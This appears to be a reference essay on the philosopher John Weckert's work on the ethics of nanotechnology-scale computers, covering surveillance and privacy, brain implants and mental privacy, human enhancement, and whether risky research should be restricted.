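# John Weckert on the ethics of very small computers, implants and converging technologies

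## What did Weckert think very small computers would change?

John Weckert is an Australian philosopher who writes on the ethics of computing. According to IGI Global's profile *John Weckert*, he earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Melbourne and a diploma in computer science at La Trobe University, and became Professor of Information Technology at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales. He was the founding editor of *NanoEthics*, which Chemistry World's *Nanotechnology gets its first ethics journal* described in 2007 as the first journal on the ethics of nanotechnology. In 2019 he received the Covey Award, which the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gives to senior scholars (Charles Sturt University, 2019).

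Around 2000 Weckert began to ask what would happen if computers became very small, very fast and able to hold enormous amounts of data. He took the question to a public forum in Sydney on 23 November 2000, announced in Charles Sturt University's *Small things, big problems?* (2000). The Research Center on Computing and Society lists his "Lilliputian Computer Ethics" among the accepted abstracts for the ETHICOMP meeting in Gdańsk on 18–20 June 2001. His essay *Lilliputian Computer Ethics* (2002) then appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. The title refers to Lilliput, the island in Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* whose people are less than six inches tall, and suggests that computers are becoming tiny too. The outline of the essay here is based on its two abstracts, one long and one very short, and the fuller arguments come from his other writings.

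### The technology as it looked in 2000

Charles Sturt University's announcement of the Sydney forum defined nanotechnology ambitiously, as building materials and machines from atoms. Gutierrez, in *Privacy Implications of Nanotechnology*, traces the idea to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman on manipulating atoms and molecules. Thirty years later, researchers at IBM arranged thirty-five xenon atoms to spell the company's name. Georgia Miller and Matthew Kearnes (2013), in *Nanotechnology, Ubiquitous Computing and The Internet of Things*, quote a more sober definition from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which describes nanotechnology as designing and producing structures and devices by controlling their shape and size at the nanometre scale. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and the scale usually covers roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. On this definition,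 nanotechnology is a set of techniques that many industries can use, and it includes making ordinary computer chips once their parts are small enough.

In 2000 President Clinton asked an audience at the California Institute of Technology to imagine all the information in the Library of Congress inside a device the size of a sugar cube, though he added that some goals like this might take twenty years or more.

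Weckert coupled nanotechnology with quantum computing, the attempt to compute with physical systems that can be in a combination of states at once. For certain problems, such a machine would need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. The pairing looks a little odd now, because the advantage is limited to those problems and many of the quantum computers that engineers have built since then sit inside large refrigerators. But Weckert's argument requires only that computers become faster and smaller and have more memory, whether or not quantum computing is the cause.

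Within a few years a wider term, "converging technologies", had come into use for the combination of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). In *Computer Ethics*, an anthology he edited, Weckert (2007) thought that together these might change people themselves, whereas earlier technology had mostly changed their surroundings.

### Old problems made worse, and new ones

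*Lilliputian Computer Ethics*, a long abstract, begins with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had just called for limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Weckert thinks this call may be extravagant, given what nanotechnology might do for medicine and the environment, but he takes the worries behind it seriously and sorts those about computing into two groups. The first group contains existing problems, most importantly privacy, that smaller, more powerful machines will make worse. The second contains three problems that had not yet arisen in any significant way: machines that behave like people, implants that blur the line between human and machine, and virtual reality that people may find hard to tell from reality.

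The two groups of problems call for very different responses. For privacy, Weckert recommends reviewing privacy legislation and how governments and corporations use personal information, and drawing up guidelines and laws for monitoring devices. He thinks the new problems could force people to rethink what humanity is, what reality is, and what makes a life meaningful and satisfying.

### Privacy

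Weckert argued that very small computers would affect privacy in three ways. Larger and faster databases would let governments and businesses collect, store and look up much more about each person. Data mining, the search of very large bodies of data for useful rules and patterns, would become more powerful as these databases improved. Small computers with new kinds of sensor would make it easier to watch workers, prisoners and others.

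Only the step about sensors concerns the small size mentioned in the title. The steps about databases and data mining concern speed and memory, and would apply equally to large computers.

The harm in data mining is the least obvious of the three, because each record may be harmless on its own. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, which Weckert reprinted in his anthology, gives the best account of this harm. One of her cases is San Diego County, which put the names, addresses, occupations, birth dates and political affiliations of 1.25 million voters on a CD-ROM and sold it. Nobody had stolen the data, but combining such records takes information out of the setting in which people gave it and lets different people use it for different ends. A reader can also infer things from the combined records that the person didn't disclose, such as a minimum of wealth from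 a house in an affluent town, or a range of likely opinions from a party registration. Defenders of the practice answered that the information was already in public view, and that a ban would interfere with other people's freedom to observe and record. Nissenbaum replies that exposing something to view is different from giving up control over it. Copyright and patents rest on that distinction, since they let authors and inventors show their work to everyone and still control its use.

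Weckert's fullest explanation from these years of why it matters that others know things about a person is in Miller and Weckert (2000), *Privacy, the Workplace and the Internet*, which he wrote with the philosopher Seumas Miller. They begin with a definition by a philosopher named Parent, who holds that people have privacy as long as others do not possess undocumented personal knowledge about them. "Personal" here means facts that most people in their society do not want widely known. Miller and Weckert object that if everyone in a society were willing to tell everyone everything, no fact would count as personal. By Parent's definition they would all still have privacy, though Miller and Weckert think they have surely given it up.

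They replace it with general points rather than a rival definition. Privacy is a condition or power that a person has in relation to other people, with respect to what they observe and what information they hold. It is also a moral right, or at least an important good. It covers a person's inner self (thoughts, beliefs, emotions and bodily states), intimate relationships, property and earnings, and certain facts about public roles, such as how someone votes. The most general point is that autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life, requires a measure of privacy. People have to reflect to plan their actions, reflection requires privacy, and anyone who knows another person's plans is in a position to thwart them.

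At work this creates a presumption against monitoring that the employer has to overcome. Miller and Weckert grant that employers have a right to a reasonable amount of work in return for wages, and that nobody likes doing a lazy colleague's work. But they doubt that efficiency or profit would often be reason enough to infringe a right, and they cite evidence that employees under computer monitoring have more problems with health, stress and morale than others do. Theft and fraud can justify some surveillance, as can poor work by a particular employee if the employer has good grounds for suspecting it. These reasons don't justify watching everyone constantly, or surveillance whose nature or extent employees don't know. Weckert's abstract mentions workers and prisoners together, but their objections to surveillance differ, because a prison may need to watch an inmate all the time to protect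 the community, while an office is rarely protecting anything that important.

An employer might answer that the staff agreed to all this when they took the job. Miller and Weckert reply that where jobs are scarce, agreement is closer to economic coercion. They add that consent does not make a treatment moral in any case, since slavery would be wrong even if some slaves did not much mind it. The point about coercion is sound, but it does little for a worker who could easily find another job. The comparison with slavery seems too strong. On Miller and Weckert's own account, a patient's consent is part of what entitles a doctor to know about bodily states that are otherwise nobody else's business, so consent must count for something where privacy is concerned. The doctor probably differs from the employer in needing the knowledge to help the person who gives it.

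Miller and Weckert were writing mainly about keystroke counts, email and logs of web use, although they already mention minute cameras and listening devices that are almost impossible to detect. If such devices were everywhere, their reasons for valuing privacy would still hold, but the practical safeguards would hold up less well. A rival who learns of a plan can thwart it, however small the device that revealed it.

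A clerk can notice a supervisor and can find out that the firm logs email, but cannot see a sensor the size of a speck of dust. Miller and Weckert discuss a university that quietly enrols in a class email list to read what students write. They put the duty of disclosure on the university, even though a suspicious student could have checked who was enrolled. An employee has no such way to check for an invisible sensor, and so depends entirely on the employer to disclose it. Nor can employees consent to monitoring they do not know about. The targeted monitoring that Miller and Weckert prefer also becomes hard to separate from general monitoring, because a sensor in the wall records the suspect and everyone who sits nearby.

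A watcher can gain access to someone's inner self without putting a device in their brain. Miller and Weckert draw on an idea from librarians, who have long kept borrowing records confidential, that what people read is very close to what they think. With a large enough record of a person's reading, searching and buying, a watcher can infer their inner self, and this requires data mining more than tiny hardware.

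Very small computers would also expose a tension in Miller and Weckert's account of privacy. They insist that a right to privacy must be something that could realistically exist, but they also refuse to let market or bureaucratic forces settle how much privacy people get. If undetectable sensors became so cheap that nobody could keep them out, the realistic amount of privacy would shrink, and the forces that spread the sensors would have settled the matter after all. A law might resolve this tension by restricting what people do with a recording, even where it cannot make the recorder visible. Weckert's call for new rules on monitoring devices makes most sense as a call for restrictions of this kind.

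In Weckert's abstract, governments and businesses collect the information. *Nano-Technology and Privacy* (2007), an article in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, argues that invisible tags and sensors would also change who collects it. The familiar image of surveillance is the Panopticon, a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell. With tags and sensors in ordinary objects, observation would be constant but local, and would not need a centre. If so, tighter rules for large government and corporate databases would address only part of the problem.

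In *Privacy in the shadow of nanotechnology*, which cites Weckert's essay, Toumey (2007) counts privacy among the more salient worries about nanotechnology. Toumey adds that the relevant devices lay more in the near future than in the present, so knowledge of them was "more speculative than empirical". That description fits the sensors, but it would not fit the databases and data mining, for which Nissenbaum had real cases nine years earlier.

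### Was it the size?

Miller and Kearnes's report for the Council of Europe describes "smart dust", tiny wireless sensors that an army could scatter over a battlefield to report continuously on vibration, light, sound and temperature. The United States aimed to have dust that could transform military surveillance by 2025. The report also lists obstacles, including power supply, unreliable transmission, false alarms and jamming. Supplying power gets harder as devices get smaller.

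In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, together with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and of selling the data without proper consent. According to the Commission, consumer reporting agencies received the data, and insurers used the resulting reports to set prices and refuse cover. The case involved all three of Weckert's steps: sensors, a large store of records, and analysis that used the records to judge a person. Nissenbaum's point also applies, since information that drivers gave off in one setting harmed them in another. But nobody had to hide a sensor, because the device was a car that the drivers had bought themselves.

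In that case the network connection, the storage and the analysis contributed most. One case cannot settle the general question, and small size did contribute, though less dramatically than the word "Lilliputian" suggests. Manufacturers put a processor, a satellite receiver and a radio into a car because these things have become small and cheap, and modern chips have components well within the nanometre range. Miniaturisation mattered here because it made computers cheap enough to put into everything, and much less because it could make them invisible. Weckert was already close to this view in 2007, when he remarked on the processors inside cars, washing machines and telephones.

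### Machines that behave like people

At the Sydney forum Weckert asked whether powerful computers that behave as humans do would have moral rights and responsibilities. In the long abstract he specifies that the machines would have to behave much as humans do in a wide variety of contexts, so a program that only plays chess, however well, does not raise the question. He claims that people would have to face the issue once machines behave that way, not that humanlike behaviour would be enough to give a machine moral standing.

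A being can have rights without responsibilities, as infants do. On one common view, a being needs interests of its own to have rights, so that things can go well or badly for it. To be responsible, it must be able to understand reasons and act on them. Behaviour seems better evidence for responsibility than for rights. A machine that weighs reasons sensibly in many different settings does much of what people expect of a responsible agent, but this behaviour doesn't settle whether it feels anything.

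Weckert dated the philosophical debate to the 1960s at least, and his anthology includes Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 essay "Can Robots be Moral?". The problem was still new in the sense that nobody yet had to decide it. Its connection with small computers is loose. Smaller components give more computing power for the same space and money, but large language models, which now come nearest to meeting Weckert's condition, mostly run in data centres that fill whole buildings.

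### Virtual reality

Weckert's only claim about virtual reality is that people may find it difficult to tell from the real thing. This combines two worries. One is that people who cannot tell which world they are in will act on false beliefs. The other is that a life spent largely in a virtual world might not be a good one, even for someone who knows which world is which. Weckert seems to have had this second worry in mind, since he expected the new technologies to reopen the question of what makes a life meaningful and satisfying. Robert Nozick had raised that question in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives its users any experience they want. He thought that people have reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not merely to have the experience of doing them. If Nozick was right, the difference between real and virtual can matter even to people who cannot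 detect it.

Later work has turned to other dangers. In *The Convergence of Virtual Reality and Social Networks*, O'Brolcháin, Jacquemard and colleagues (2016), who cite Weckert's essay, consider a world in which much of the population has a presence in shared virtual environments. Their subtitle names threats to privacy and autonomy. Whoever runs such an environment could record everything its users do there, so virtual reality here raises an old problem that computers make worse.

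## Would implants threaten a person's identity, privacy and control over their own life?

Many people already use devices in or on the body to make up for something it does badly. In his introduction to *Computer Ethics*, Weckert mentions artificial limbs, spectacles, dentures and cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a sense of sound by stimulating the auditory nerve. These devices change their users only by bringing them closer to what most people can do. Weckert thought converging technologies might go further and produce enhancements, which he defines as changes that give someone abilities beyond the normal human range. His examples include the eyesight of an eagle, the hearing of a dog, and transmitters and receivers connected to the brain, through which people could communicate directly with machines or with each other. Most of his worries about implants concern enhancements.

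### Treatment and enhancement

The line between treatment and enhancement is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Two years later Weckert returned to it in *Ethics of Human Enhancement* (Allhoff, Lin and colleagues, 2009), a report he helped to write for the US National Science Foundation. The report counts steroids as treatment when they restore strength to a patient with muscular dystrophy, and as enhancement when a healthy athlete takes them. Other cases are harder to classify. A vaccine cures no existing disease, but few people want to class it with doping. If a genius drops to average intelligence after a head injury, an operation that restores her intelligence will lift her far above the normal range.

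Allhoff and colleagues answer with the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet a heap still differs from a bare floor. Treatment and enhancement can likewise differ even if nobody can say where one ends. That seems right, but it shows only that the distinction exists, and they leave open whether it matters morally.

Even the cochlear implant is a disputed example. According to the 2009 report, some deaf people do not regard deafness as something to treat, because deaf people have their own language and community. On that view, the implant doesn't bring a deaf child up to normal, because there was nothing wrong with the child.

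Brain implants blur the line between treatment and enhancement in another way. In *The Merge*, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant is a treatment because it gives him back the use of a computer. By Weckert's definition it is also an enhancement, because people who are not paralysed cannot work a computer by thought alone.

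Weckert listed the blurring of human and machine among the new problems that small computers would bring. According to Vance, Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, part human and part machine. He had relied on a stick held in his mouth, and the implant gave him more control over his life. So mixing human and machine does not seem harmful in itself.

An implant could still affect how people see themselves. Allhoff and colleagues ask why a chip in the head should count as an enhancement when a telephone that does the same job is only a tool. They suggest that because the chip is always on and its owner can't leave it behind, it changes a person's sense of who they are more than owning a gadget does. They admit that clothing with built-in electronics is a borderline case.

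### Control over what one wants

Weckert uses two examples from the early 2000s to show where implants might lead. In one, scientists steered a rat by remote control. They stimulated its whiskers as a cue, and when the rat made the right move, they stimulated the reward centres of its brain, which gave it a feeling of well-being. Weckert says the rat was doing what it wanted, but the scientists controlled what it wanted.

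The rat had no say in what it wanted, though it was free if freedom means only that nothing stops a creature from doing what it wants. This may be no great loss for a rat, since rats probably don't ask themselves whether their wants are good, as people do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that an addict can want a drug and also want to be rid of that desire. A person steered like the rat could lose the power to act on an objection to their own desires, and might stop objecting at all.

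Other people shape everyone's wants, starting with an upbringing nobody chooses. Trainers also reward dogs with biscuits, and employers pay wages. But a biscuit works because the dog already likes biscuits, and an employee can decide that the pay isn't worth it. The scientists produced the good feeling directly and attached it to whichever turn they needed. A person in that position could hardly weigh the reward against other things, because the stimulation would be changing the preferences they used to weigh it. Asking afterwards whether they were content would not help much either, because the device would be producing that contentment.

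Allhoff and colleagues imagine a human version, a "citizen chip" in the brain that makes people unswervingly patriotic and gives them values they would not otherwise hold. They also ask whether an army might connect its orders directly to the parts of soldiers' brains that control decisions and movement. They think such devices would at some point go beyond what anyone should allow, let alone require, but they don't say where that point lies. The rat example suggests one possible place. A soldier whose arm moved on someone else's command would still know his own mind and could be horrified by what the arm did, but if his decisions came from outside, he might feel no horror, and it is much less clear that he would still be the same person and able to object.

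Weckert's other example is Kevin Warwick, a British researcher who had implants in his arms. He used them to exchange signals with machines and with his wife, who also had implants. Warwick looked forward to cyborgs with extra senses and the best of human and machine brains. His experiment is much less troubling than the rat experiment, mainly because he chose it. The contact was also limited, since an implant in the arm carries nerve signals, which are very different from thoughts.

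### Privacy of thought

Weckert's argument about privacy concerns direct communication between brains, a possibility that Warwick's experiment only suggests. Weckert says he is very grateful that his thoughts are more or less his alone, mainly because he doesn't control them the way he controls his actions, rather than because he sets out to think things he shouldn't. If a link between brains revealed his thoughts, others would learn things he had never decided to tell them. He would have less control over what people knew about him, which he counts as a loss of autonomy, and governments and employers could control him more easily.

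The premise about control is convincing, and it makes thoughts different from most other things people keep private. People can change how they behave in front of a camera, but they cannot reliably stop a thought from occurring to them. Weckert's other main premise, that the link would carry thoughts its user had not chosen to send, is less secure. A telephone connects two people without transmitting everything they say at home, and whether a brain link would be similarly selective depends on how engineers build it. Experiments have begun to give some evidence on this question.

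Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, all of whom had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to the nerve disease ALS. Existing speech implants decode attempts to speak, which tire the user. The researchers tested whether they could decode words that a person only says silently, and did so in real time in three participants. With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

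These participants were deliberately saying set sentences to themselves. Weckert worries about thoughts that nobody meant to share, so the tests without such instructions matter more here. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could tell which arrows she was holding in mind from activity in a speech area of her brain, probably because she was silently repeating "up, right, up". They could not do this when she memorised a single arrow or the shape of a line, which gave her little reason to use words. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the computer decoded rose as they counted. When participants simply thought about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

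In the brain, silent speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech, so even a decoder that Kunz and colleagues had trained only on attempted speech picked up some silent speech. This is a small version of Weckert's problem, because a device built to transmit what its user tries to say can also pick up what the user is only thinking. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a review of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for speech, describes such involuntary output as an intrusion on mental privacy even when the decoder is poor and nobody is spying.

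Kunz and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a decoder to treat silent speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. They also built a lock that opened only when the user silently said a keyword, and in live tests with one participant it responded correctly 98.75% of the time. So Weckert's conclusion does not follow from the technology alone, since designers can give users a good deal of control over what an implant reveals. But the lock protects users only if they are free to keep it closed, and an employer who could insist that an employee use the keyword would be in much the position that Weckert feared.

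Weckert's argument is about enhancement, but the evidence comes from patients. Patients who need an implant to speak may have more at stake than healthy people who want one for convenience, because patients cannot easily refuse one with poor safeguards.

The devices are improving but remain in trials. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reports in *420亿估值背后* (2026) that Neuralink released a video in July 2026 of a trial participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company's speech implant has also turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, in the voice the patient had before falling ill. Because these devices send signals out of the brain, they bear on privacy of thought but hardly on the rat's predicament, which came from signals sent into its brain.

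In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) similarly distinguishes exposure, when others gain access to someone's mental life, from interference, when they change it. He also points out that exposure needn't involve decoding thoughts. A firm can use brain signals to estimate how tired or attentive a worker is, or how likely to develop an illness, and treat the worker accordingly. This resembles the mining of databases that worried Weckert, and it doesn't require surgery. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes devices paired with algorithms that predict when people will be most productive and when they should take a break. This seems a more immediate danger to employees than a link between brains.

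Lawmakers have started to respond. The Russian news agency АПН, in *Калифорнийские законодатели пытаются не дать нейроинтерфейсам превратиться в инструмент постоянного контроля людей* (2026), set out the terms of a Californian bill, AB 1883, as they stood in August 2026. The bill barred employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict workers' emotional states. It also barred them from using these tools to collect data measured directly from the nervous system, except for safety and for some purposes such as defence, aviation and space programmes. Each violation carried a fine of up to $500. By November the law firm Morrison & Foerster, in *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, was describing California as breaking new ground in regulating the collection of neural data at work.

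Protection is patchy elsewhere in the United States. Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes new state laws on consumer data from the nervous system. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. All these rules deal with employers and businesses, but Weckert was at least as worried about governments, and consumer data rules do little to stop a government from finding out what its citizens think.

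### Would enhanced people understand one another?

Weckert assumes that people free to choose enhancements will choose different ones and then have experiences others cannot imagine. He describes himself as a conservative, unenhanced human, fairly happy as he is, and wonders whether he could communicate easily with highly enhanced neighbours. If he couldn't, society might hold together less well.

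Allhoff and colleagues take the missing premise, that communication depends on shared experience, from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it. On their reading, sharing a language involves sharing a form of life, which humans do because they have similar bodies and the same sense organs. They conclude that communication would almost certainly become harder if some people could, for instance, navigate by echoes as bats do. They add that enhanced people may be less social than people are now and may not mind.

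They also concede that sighted people can communicate with people who have impaired sight, which seems more important than they allow. Someone blind from birth lacks a whole kind of experience, a bigger difference than that between ordinary eyesight and an eagle's, but can still talk with sighted people about almost anything. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and their neighbours don't find them hard to understand. So new senses alone probably wouldn't prevent most conversation.

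Differences in thinking could be more serious. If some people could follow an argument many times longer than others could hold in mind, the others might have to take its conclusion on trust. That would make it hard for the two groups to deliberate as equals. It might also strain friendship if, as the 2009 report suggests, Aristotle was right that real friends must be equals.

### The good life as a guide

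Weckert's last and most ambitious argument starts from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that technology exists to promote well-being by adapting people's surroundings to what they want. Weckert thinks this gives technology a usable goal because people around the world are more or less alike, so we know in general what makes them happy and what makes them suffer. Enhancement would change people as well as their surroundings. If people became very different from one another, they might not know how to relieve each other's suffering or increase each other's pleasure. Without a common humanity, "the good life" would become vacuous as a goal for technology. Weckert says this may not matter, but he thinks it should make people reconsider what technology is for.

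One reply is that people already differ greatly but still share needs. A monk and a boxer want very different lives, but hunger or imprisonment would be bad for both. The 2009 report includes a version of this reply from the computer ethicist James Moor, who argues that everyone shares the core values of life, happiness and autonomy. To exercise their autonomy, people also need ability, security, knowledge, freedom, opportunity and resources. They weigh these goods differently, so their ideas of a good life differ, though not radically.

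Allhoff and colleagues answer that Moor, like Aristotle, was talking about humans as they are now. They then repeat Weckert's earlier argument almost word for word. But their answer is incomplete because they don't say which enhancements would remove the needs Moor lists. Someone with an eagle's eyesight or a chip that improved their memory would still want to stay alive and run their own life. Moor's list would remain a reasonable guide for most of the enhancements Weckert mentions.

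Weckert also concludes too quickly that if we do not know what is good for someone, we can say nothing useful about it. Even if I cannot guess what my neighbour's new sense is like, I can ask whether it hurts. His argument therefore depends on the previous one, because asking fails only if communication has broken down.

It is much stronger for changes like the one in the rat. Ortega's goal assumes that people's wants are fixed, at least for the moment, and that technology has to satisfy them. If engineers could also set those wants, an implant that made people content with damp, crowded housing would meet the goal as well as better housing would. To explain what is wrong with such an implant, we would need an idea of the good life that doesn't depend only on what people want.

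Another way to defend common humanity is to value it simply because it is ours, much as people love their families without thinking them the best in the world. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu explored this idea in a 2016 collection. According to *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Campbell and Nyholm's review of the collection, the three found the resulting reasons too weak and limited to support a strong objection to enhancement.

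### The case for enhancement, and "playing God"

Weckert's introduction says little about why anyone should want enhancements, but the 2009 report discusses the case for them at more length. It starts with the argument from freedom that if changing my body harms nobody else, it is hard to see why the state should stop me. Allhoff and colleagues think a right to enhancement might follow from the rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, although other people's rights or extreme harm could override it. They expect enhancement to increase productivity and lead to more intellectual breakthroughs, and note that even the worst-off might benefit if a few enhanced people became better at solving environmental problems. They also think enhancement is close to an obligation in some cases, most obviously vaccination, if it counts as enhancement.

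They don't think freedom settles the matter. Employers or competitors may press people into accepting an enhancement, patients may not understand the risks, and choices that each do little harm can do a lot of harm when millions of people make them. Rules can also increase freedom, as traffic laws do by making it safer to drive fast. They therefore favour something between a ban and no restrictions. The argument from freedom also gives little support to a device that takes away its user's ability to reconsider, as the case of the rat shows.

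In *Playing God* (2016), Weckert later asked what the charge that enhancement is "playing God" could mean in non-religious terms. He takes it to mean that technology is rapidly extending what people can control in humans, life and matter, which puts them in unfamiliar situations where they are not competent to make good decisions. His main example is geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate. He also considers whether the charge means interfering with nature, but if humans are part of nature, whatever they do is as natural as a bird building a nest.

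This is a better argument than the one about the vacuous good life. If it is right, some lives would still be good for enhanced people, but we are in a poor position to know which. However, people can become more competent with experience, so the argument is stronger against large, sudden or irreversible changes than against small, reversible ones. An enhancement that improved judgement might even increase the competence that Weckert finds lacking.

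The answer also depends on the enhancement. Campbell and Nyholm complain that most of the collection, which includes Weckert's chapter, discusses enhancement in general, although changes to memory and changes to mood may deserve different verdicts. People's competence to judge an enhancement also depends on which one it is. Doctors and patients have had decades to learn how cochlear implants affect people's lives, but nobody has comparable experience of a direct link between two minds.

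## Should research on such technologies be restricted?

Two computer scientists had called for restraint before Weckert did. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that some uses of computers were "obscene", by which he meant that the mere thought of them should disgust a civilised person. His examples were connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer, and replacing a human being with a computer in work that requires respect, understanding and love. He also urged great caution about any application with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared mass destruction, and warned in *Wired* in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and do damage as they spread. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the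 most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Weizenbaum's appeal to disgust is less convincing now, since the implants that let paralysed people use a computer grew out of research that connected animals' brains to machines. Weckert relies instead on the harm that research might do. He thought Joy's call might be extravagant, but in his long abstract he asked which controls might be justified, and he wanted people to reconsider what researchers and developers are accountable for. The abstract does not name any controls, but he had published a fuller argument by May 2001.

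### Forbidden knowledge

In *IT Research and Development*, Weckert (2001) separated knowledge from the methods of gaining it and from its uses. Methods that harm people are clearly wrong, and so are most harmful uses. But he found it hard to make sense of the idea that knowledge could be bad in itself. Even Joy wanted to limit knowledge only as a way to limit the technologies that would come from it.

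Any case for forbidding knowledge therefore has to rest on its consequences, which Weckert divides into physical and mental. Knowledge has physical consequences only when people use it. Most knowledge has both good and bad uses, and Weckert does not want to lose the good ones, so the possibility of a bad use isn't enough to justify forbidding it. He has in mind knowledge that people will almost certainly use to do harm, which may be preventable only by preventing the discovery. He gives no example, perhaps because few discoveries are so one-sided.

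Knowledge can have mental consequences even if nobody uses it, since simply knowing something may make life worse. Weckert quotes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who thought that humans are not suited to cope with certain information, and that a life without uncertainty about fundamental matters would no longer be a human one. Weckert's own example is of researchers learning how to build machines that behaved exactly like humans but were obviously deterministic and had no free will. People would have to change how they saw themselves, and Weckert wonders whether they could cope. He thinks a plausible argument can be made for forbidding such knowledge too.

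This argument seems much weaker than the one about physical harm. The machines would show that something can behave like a person without free will, but not that people lack it. Many philosophers also think that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, so they wouldn't conclude that the machines lacked free will just because they were deterministic. A ban also wouldn't protect people very well. To justify it, a government would have to explain what the research might reveal, and that explanation would itself convey most of the disturbing idea. A ban on weapons research has a better chance of working, because knowing that a weapon is possible doesn't tell anyone how to build it.

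### Baltimore's case for free research

The biologist David Baltimore argued in 1979 against political control of science. He thought any criteria for restricting research would reflect the dominant ideology, and that restrictions would probably disrupt science in general without achieving their specific aim. Weckert finds four supporting arguments in Baltimore's work and answers each.

Baltimore used the term "Error of Futurism" for the belief that anyone can predict the results of research well enough to decide what to restrict. Weckert's example is Weizenbaum's prediction that research on speech recognition could lead to nothing useful. By 2001, that research was helping people with certain disabilities to use computers. Weckert replies to Baltimore that people often have to act on uncertain predictions, and research should be no exception. He could have added that letting research go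 ahead also relies on a prediction, namely that it won't do too much harm.

Baltimore took from John Stuart Mill the argument that free expression produces new ideas, gives people more choices and makes life richer. Weckert accepts this but points out that free expression can conflict with other goods, and that society generally restricts actions likely to harm others. Mill also accepted limits on harmful actions, though he gave opinions much more protection. Whether research should be restricted therefore depends largely on whether it is more like speech or action. Publishing a proof is close to speech, while releasing a machine that copies itself is plainly an action.

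Baltimore also feared that repression in science would spread to other areas and make society more fearful. Weckert answers that society already restricts drunk driving and experiments on human subjects, and that these restrictions surely reduce fear. But on his own distinction, the rules about human subjects restrict a method, and the law on drunk driving has nothing to do with knowledge. Neither example shows that a society could forbid knowledge itself without the effects Baltimore feared.

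Finally, Baltimore argued that science is so unpredictable that forbidden knowledge may emerge from research that nobody thought to forbid. Weckert says this is true but irrelevant, because a restriction can still make the discovery less likely. It can also delay the discovery, which helps if defences take time to build. But his reply does not consider that if only careful researchers respect the restriction, the discovery will be left to careless ones.

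Baltimore admitted that his arguments weaken as research moves towards applications. This concession matters a great deal for small computers, because work on a tiny sensor is usually much closer to an application than the basic research he was defending.

### The shifting burden of proof

Weckert concludes that restricting research is permissible and occasionally even obligatory, but he wants a presumption in favour of freedom, so anyone proposing a restriction must justify it. He is also drawn to the opposite view, that once research looks likely to cause harm, its supporters should have to show that it is safe. He combines the two by leaving researchers free until someone makes a prima facie case (one strong enough to need an answer) that their work is dangerous. The burden of proof then shifts to the researchers, who should not begin or continue until they have made a good case that the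 work is safe.

Weckert does not apply the rule to a particular project, but an invented example shows how it would work. Suppose a university laboratory wants to build sensors the size of dust grains that tell farmers how dry their soil is. At first the laboratory does not need to give any special defence of the work. A critic says that such sensors might one day be used to spy on people, but that is true of many sensors, so the work continues. Then a student scatters some prototypes in an office and finds that they pick up vibrations well enough to reconstruct a conversation, and that nobody can find them all afterwards. Now the critic has a prima facie case and the laboratory has to stop. It could start again by showing, for example, that a redesigned sensor responds only to moisture and stops working after one season.

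But the laboratory can hardly show this without building and testing the new sensor, and the rule has stopped that research. Taken literally, the rule could make a temporary halt permanent. The obvious fix is to allow whatever research is needed to test safety, under suitable precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar proposal by Alan Randall, who wants precautions both to protect people from a threat and to produce more evidence about it.

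Even a successful redesign would make only the laboratory's own sensors safe. Anyone who had read its papers could still build the version that listens. The laboratory's case therefore depends on whether it is responsible only for its product or also for the knowledge it has published.

Weckert is not very precise about what a prima facie case has to show. In one place he says it must show that the research will "most likely" cause harm, and in another only that the research is dangerous. These standards differ because a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe is dangerous even though the catastrophe is unlikely. Joy's fear of machines that copy themselves might shift the burden of proof under the looser standard but not under the stricter one. But if the standard is too loose, anyone can stop a research programme by imagining a way it could cause harm.

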